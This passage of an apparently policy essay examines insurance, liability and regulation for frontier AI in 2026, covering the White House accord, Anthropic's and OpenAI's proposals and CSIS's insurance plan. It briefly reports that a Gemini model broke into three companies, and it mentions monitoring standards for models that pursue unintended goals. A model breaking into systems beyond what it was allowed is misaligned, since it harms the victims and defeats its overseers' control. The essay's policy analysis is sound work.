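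Winter and Bullock say governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on preparation, since even a 5 percent chance of improving the outcome would justify it. But preparation also requires people who can test frontier models, and they are scarce. Their estimate of the burden on developers is more convincing. Under the abandoned federal reporting rule, about five companies would each have had to email the government every few months.

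The harder problem is keeping the capacity once a government has built it. One president created the reporting proposal by executive action and the next ended it, and the federal testing centre's staff have come under pressure to answer to the White House. An agency would be safer from both cancellation and political pressure if a statute gave it a budget, access to models and some independence. Congress would have to pass that statute, presumably over some of the same opposition that has held up the FRONTIER Act. However, Wiblin thinks whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reporting might attract large majorities in both parties.

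## How private rules help or hinder public ones

Insurers, auditors and AI companies are writing rules for AI while Congress is still debating a statute. Private rules complement public ones if each makes the other work better. Michigan, for example, made insurance compulsory for fuel tanks and inspected them, and insurers charged more for the dangerous ones. Private rules substitute for public ones if they make a government less likely to write or enforce its own. The same scheme can have both effects, since one legislator may use an insurer's data to draft a law while another sees the insurer's success and decides that no law is necessary.

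### Laws that create demand for insurance

A bank that buys a voice agent can require the seller to carry insurance, but the bank does this to protect itself. Nobody in that deal represents the other people a frontier model might harm. A developer has little reason to insure against harm to them unless a court could make it pay damages or the law requires it to have insurance to operate. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory for drivers in 1927, and CSIS notes that every other state except New Hampshire eventually did the same.

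Governments can also use insurance to enforce rules that have nothing to do with accidents. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off maritime insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so the tankers could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, can train and sell a model without insurance. A legislature could change that, for instance by requiring proof of insurance before anyone uses a very large amount of computing power for training.

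A badly designed insurance requirement would lead companies to buy many policies without making AI much safer. Trout imagines a law that makes a wide range of AI developers and users each carry about $100 million of cover, lets insurers exclude catastrophes, and accepts captive insurers. Several insurers would probably compete for the business, and he expects them to spread their attention over many small clients and mostly wait to see what claims came in. The largest developers would insure themselves through their captives.

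### The administration's turn to liability

In October 2026 the Trump administration began to present lawsuits as an alternative to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks argued that existing liability law would work better than new regulation, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). The president said the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned developers to report incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not specify what would happen to developers that didn't.

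Greater liability should help insurance work as regulation, because developers would have more reason to buy cover and insurers would have more to lose from a careless client. But a task force cannot create liability by issuing a warning, and legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may not be strong enough. Courts also have few precedents for dividing blame between the developer of an agent and the customer who gave it instructions.

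Uncertainty about who must pay for damage makes insurance more expensive. Suppose an AI agent does $10 million of damage, and the developer and its customer have different insurers. If each insurer cautiously assumes that its own client will have to pay 80 percent, the two premiums together will reflect $16 million of damages, though the victim can collect only $10 million. Either insurer might also exclude such accidents from coverage. A statute that settled who pays would help insurers more than another warning would.

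The task force changed direction at a White House meeting on 12 November, when its officials advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report more incidents. Details are limited because the account in Eastland (2026), *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, relies on an unnamed official.

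Regulatory liability means penalties that agencies impose, so the advice would not stop victims from suing. It would therefore do little to reduce what a liability insurer expects to pay, especially since many policies exclude fines. It could help insurers more by producing the incident data they lack, but only if agencies share it. Some reports would also help victims prove their cases, which would increase claims.

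An invented example suggests that leniency alone will not persuade many companies to report incidents. A developer's agent does $20 million of damage to another company, which has a 30 percent chance of discovering who was responsible if the developer keeps quiet. The government would fine the developer $15 million if it found out. Reporting the incident costs the developer $35 million in damages and fines, while silence costs it 30 percent of that on average, or $10.5 million. If the government waives the fine for companies that report, reporting still costs $20 million, so silence remains cheaper.

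The government could change the developer's decision by adding a penalty for concealment, which would have to be about $82 million without the waiver but only about $32 million with it. The example leaves out the developer's reputation and its managers' consciences, which may matter a lot. But it suggests that the threats of October and the leniency of November would work better together than separately, if a law gave the threats some force.

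### Private rules that prepare the way for law

Fire codes show how a private rule can become a public one. Fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it still drafts model codes that have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them. According to CSIS, governments nearly always adopt them, partly because insurers grade how rigorously each community enforces its code and use the grades to set premiums. The model codes also give legislators a text that specialists have already worked out.

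AI companies have begun to test a few requirements in a similar way. In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI followed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes making such evaluators a legal requirement (Amodei, 2026). thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A legislature that knows this can write rules about confidentiality and access before it makes evaluators compulsory.

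Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training an advanced model before using it in research to improve future models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek account of his essay. The shorter wait could show how much evaluators can find in two weeks. But it will be a poor guide to the drawbacks of a delay four to six times as long, which are what rival companies will argue about.

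Insurers and auditors can also help governments prepare to regulate AI. Firms that test customer-service agents for AIUC-1 are training people who could later work on Illinois's compulsory audits, and legislators may learn from insurance claims which precautions prevent losses. But someone who can make a chatbot promise an improper refund may not know how to test whether a model would help build a weapon, so this preparation is most useful for laws about everyday harms.

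State insurance regulators could also influence AI companies they have no direct authority over, through the insurers that buy those companies' models. Mondaq reports that 12 states have piloted a set of questions for examining how insurers use AI. Examiners can ask how an insurer oversees models it buys from others, so insurers will probably demand more documents and audit rights from their suppliers. This influence would mainly cover matters such as discrimination and privacy.

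### Crowding out

If a private regime seems to work, a government may decide not to hire its own experts. When the private regime later fails, or a danger appears that costs insurers nothing, no official knows enough to step in. Trout calls this worry "very warranted" and cites Leicht among those who have raised it about AI. Cyber insurance offers some support for it, because Schwarcz and Wolff think the US government could have required incident reports twenty years earlier if it had not left the job to insurers.

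Trout, who works for AIUC, replies that private regulation sometimes strengthens public regulation. Companies may police themselves better when they fear the government will otherwise intervene. Partnerships between agencies and companies can pool incident data. Insurers can also try out a standard or safety device and then lobby to make it compulsory, as they did with airbags. Trout says settling the matter would need a paper of its own.

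His replies show that crowding out is avoidable if the government is competent. A developer has no reason to fear intervention by an agency that cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one. The airbag campaign also began with a federal rule, which State Farm went to court to save. Insurers helped in that case because a public regulator already existed and had done the technical work.

Compulsory insurance might also create a powerful lobby against liability, since insurers pay when their clients lose in court. Trout offers three reassurances. Lawyers who represent injured people balance the insurers' lawyers within bar associations. Courts in many places award more when they know the defendant is insured. A study of American laws from the 1970s and 1980s that restricted lawsuits found surprisingly little evidence that insurers had much influence on them.

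Only the study deals directly with lobbying, and its results may not carry over to AI. Insurers of frontier developers would be on the same side as some of the richest companies in the world. Those developers would own the mutual insurer that Trout prefers, so it could hardly lobby for the people they harm.

### The White House accord as a test

On 29 September 2026, the president and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a good case for judging whether private promises displace law. The second column of the table follows the wording quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

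| Layer | What each company promises | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models during training and use, and to make sure they do not hack other systems | When a company must stop |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | How much authority the team has |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent body assess the controls | Who qualifies and how they should test |
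| Independent board committee | To oversee the controls and receive the reports | Whether anyone outside the company sees the reports |

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. One company could keep its promise by hiring a demanding auditor and another by hiring a lenient one. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could reduce this difference.

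The president called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* explains. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so a signatory that falsely claimed to have held audits might end up in court. A signatory that withdrew would probably face only embarrassment. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft and the chip designer AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

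Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company breaking its commitments is enough to endanger the public, InfoCom reports. Even if each of the six companies had a 95 percent chance of keeping its word in a given year, independently of the others, there would be about a 26 percent chance that at least one would break it.

The signatories acknowledged that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law, but the administration's conduct suggests that it wanted the accord in place of new rules, at least for now. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Within two weeks, senior officials were arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary.

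It is harder to show that the accord displaced any legislation. Congress had passed no frontier safety law before September either, and in November Trahan made her bill stricter. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, said in November that he was working with the signatories on shared industry standards and that more companies could join. Congress might later adopt those standards, as towns adopted fire codes, but this would change little if the companies write down only what they already do.

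### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI says it wants both private and public rules. Three weeks before the accord, Lehane wrote that any industry standards would "complement—not replace" mandatory federal safeguards. OpenAI wants to start with standards for monitoring models that pursue a goal in ways their developers did not intend, and is willing to develop them with other companies without government support. It also favours what it calls reverse federalism, in which states pass similar laws and Congress eventually turns them into a national law.

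A company can sincerely support both voluntary standards and legislation and still end up following only the standards, because companies can agree on a standard while a bill is waiting for a hearing. Once voluntary standards exist, OpenAI's position will therefore be easier to judge by how hard it lobbies for legislation.

Anthropic published more detailed demands on 30 November. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new model before training it or using it internally, and government agencies or bodies they license would test it. Mathur explains in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if they judged the risk unacceptable. States could pass stricter laws than the federal law.

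Anthropic's position on liability may matter most to insurers, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026). Amodei, quoted by thezvi, writes that regulation should add to tort liability and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. Ball's plan and a bill in Ohio take the opposite approach. CSIS explains that under the Ohio bill, a developer with a licensed verifier's approval would be presumed not liable for the risks the verifier had checked. An injured person could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as lying to the verifier.

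An insurer whose client had that protection would pay fewer claims and have less reason to look for dangers the verifier had missed. Amodei's approach preserves that incentive, though perhaps not fully. He would hold developers liable only when they fail to take reasonable care, whereas Trout prefers strict liability. Under Amodei's rule, a developer that had passed every compulsory test could tell a jury that it had been careful, and juries might often agree. Insurers would then pay less even though the law gave developers no formal protection.

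Some critics object to Anthropic having so much influence over the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition. A leading company may prefer speed limits that keep its rivals behind. That is a good reason for legislators to choose the limits, though it does not show that the limits are wrong.

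Others think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. thezvi supports Amodei's principles but doubts that mandatory risk reports will have much effect on a company determined to evade them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own. A law can make a company write a document without changing how the company makes decisions.

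### CSIS's four proposals

CSIS wants governments to repair the insurance market so that insurers set conditions for using AI instead of just excluding AI from coverage. Fathom sponsored the research and promotes one of its four proposals, a system of licensed verifiers.

CSIS assesses generative AI against nine criteria that the insurance industry uses to decide whether it can insure a risk. It concludes that generative AI clearly fails three of them, because the largest possible loss is too big, nobody knows how often losses will occur, and clients know far more about their own use of AI than insurers do.

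| Proposal | Who would act | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| A shared database of AI incidents | NIST, and Congress for the compulsory part | Insurers do not know how often AI fails or what a failure costs |
| A working group on exclusions | State insurance commissioners, with federal agencies | Businesses and officials do not know which AI losses existing policies cover |
| A federal backstop, prepared now and introduced later | Congress | The largest losses exceed what private insurers can pay |
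| Licensed verifiers and common standards | NIST, states and Congress | Insurers cannot see how clients use and control AI |

The database comes first because the other proposals need its data. Its voluntary half would copy the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send in tens of thousands of near-miss reports a year because the system removes their names and gives them some protection from punishment. The mandatory half would require companies to report severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure.

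CSIS argues that AI incidents are safer to share than software flaws, since a report that a model invented a medical code gives attackers nothing useful. That is true of ordinary mistakes, but a report explaining how someone got round a model's safeguards against biological weapons could be very useful to an attacker, so the database would need to restrict some entries.

The working group would recommend how broad AI exclusions should be. Berkley's exclusion applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because the person suing it mentioned AI. The group would also set a deadline for insurers to state whether each kind of policy covers AI losses, as Lloyd's did for cyber losses in 2019. Some insurers would respond by adding exclusions, but their customers would at least discover the gap before an accident.

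CSIS favours a layered backstop like that of the nuclear system and wants Congress to wait for loss data before setting the amounts. Congress would also have to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe and who certifies that one has occurred. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, and settled only in January 2024. CSIS says a backstop that never pays out would cost nothing, but it overlooks the possibility that developers would take less care if they expected the government to pay.

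Weil compares verifiers with credit-rating agencies. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence, and that an insurer relying on their work would still have its own money at stake. The second point is persuasive only for losses up to the policy's limit. CSIS also suggests that California's elected insurance commissioner could, without a new law, encourage insurers to offer better terms for verified systems.

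Sharkey and Abraham think worries about insuring AI are exaggerated and expect a market to develop without this help. CSIS replies that with better information the market would develop years sooner, which seems right. But one aim of the plan is to speed up AI adoption. If insurance made each use of AI somewhat safer while companies used it much more, total harm could rise.

### What only a government can do

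An insurer can require only its own clients to report incidents. Google revealed in September 2026, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Other companies could have used those four months to check for the same weakness. Illinois now requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whether or not they have insurance.

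A government can also stop a deployment against the developer's wishes. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. The company can resume whenever it likes, with or without insurance. A regulator with the power Amodei proposes could forbid the release and also internal use, which customers would not see.

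Private bodies lack the authority and the secret intelligence to act on dangers to national security. The Trump administration has used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to CSIS. Amodei wants the government to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to cut off remote access from China to data centres. An insurer could refuse to cover a company that sold such equipment, but it could not stop the sale or negotiate with Beijing about what either country would build.

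A law can bind developers that buy no insurance and seek no certificate. Some go uninsured because they can pay for their own accidents or because they have little to lose. A group that gives its model away may have no customers to demand a certificate. But officials can enforce the law only if they can find the developer and have jurisdiction over it, which may be impossible if someone abroad has already put the model online.
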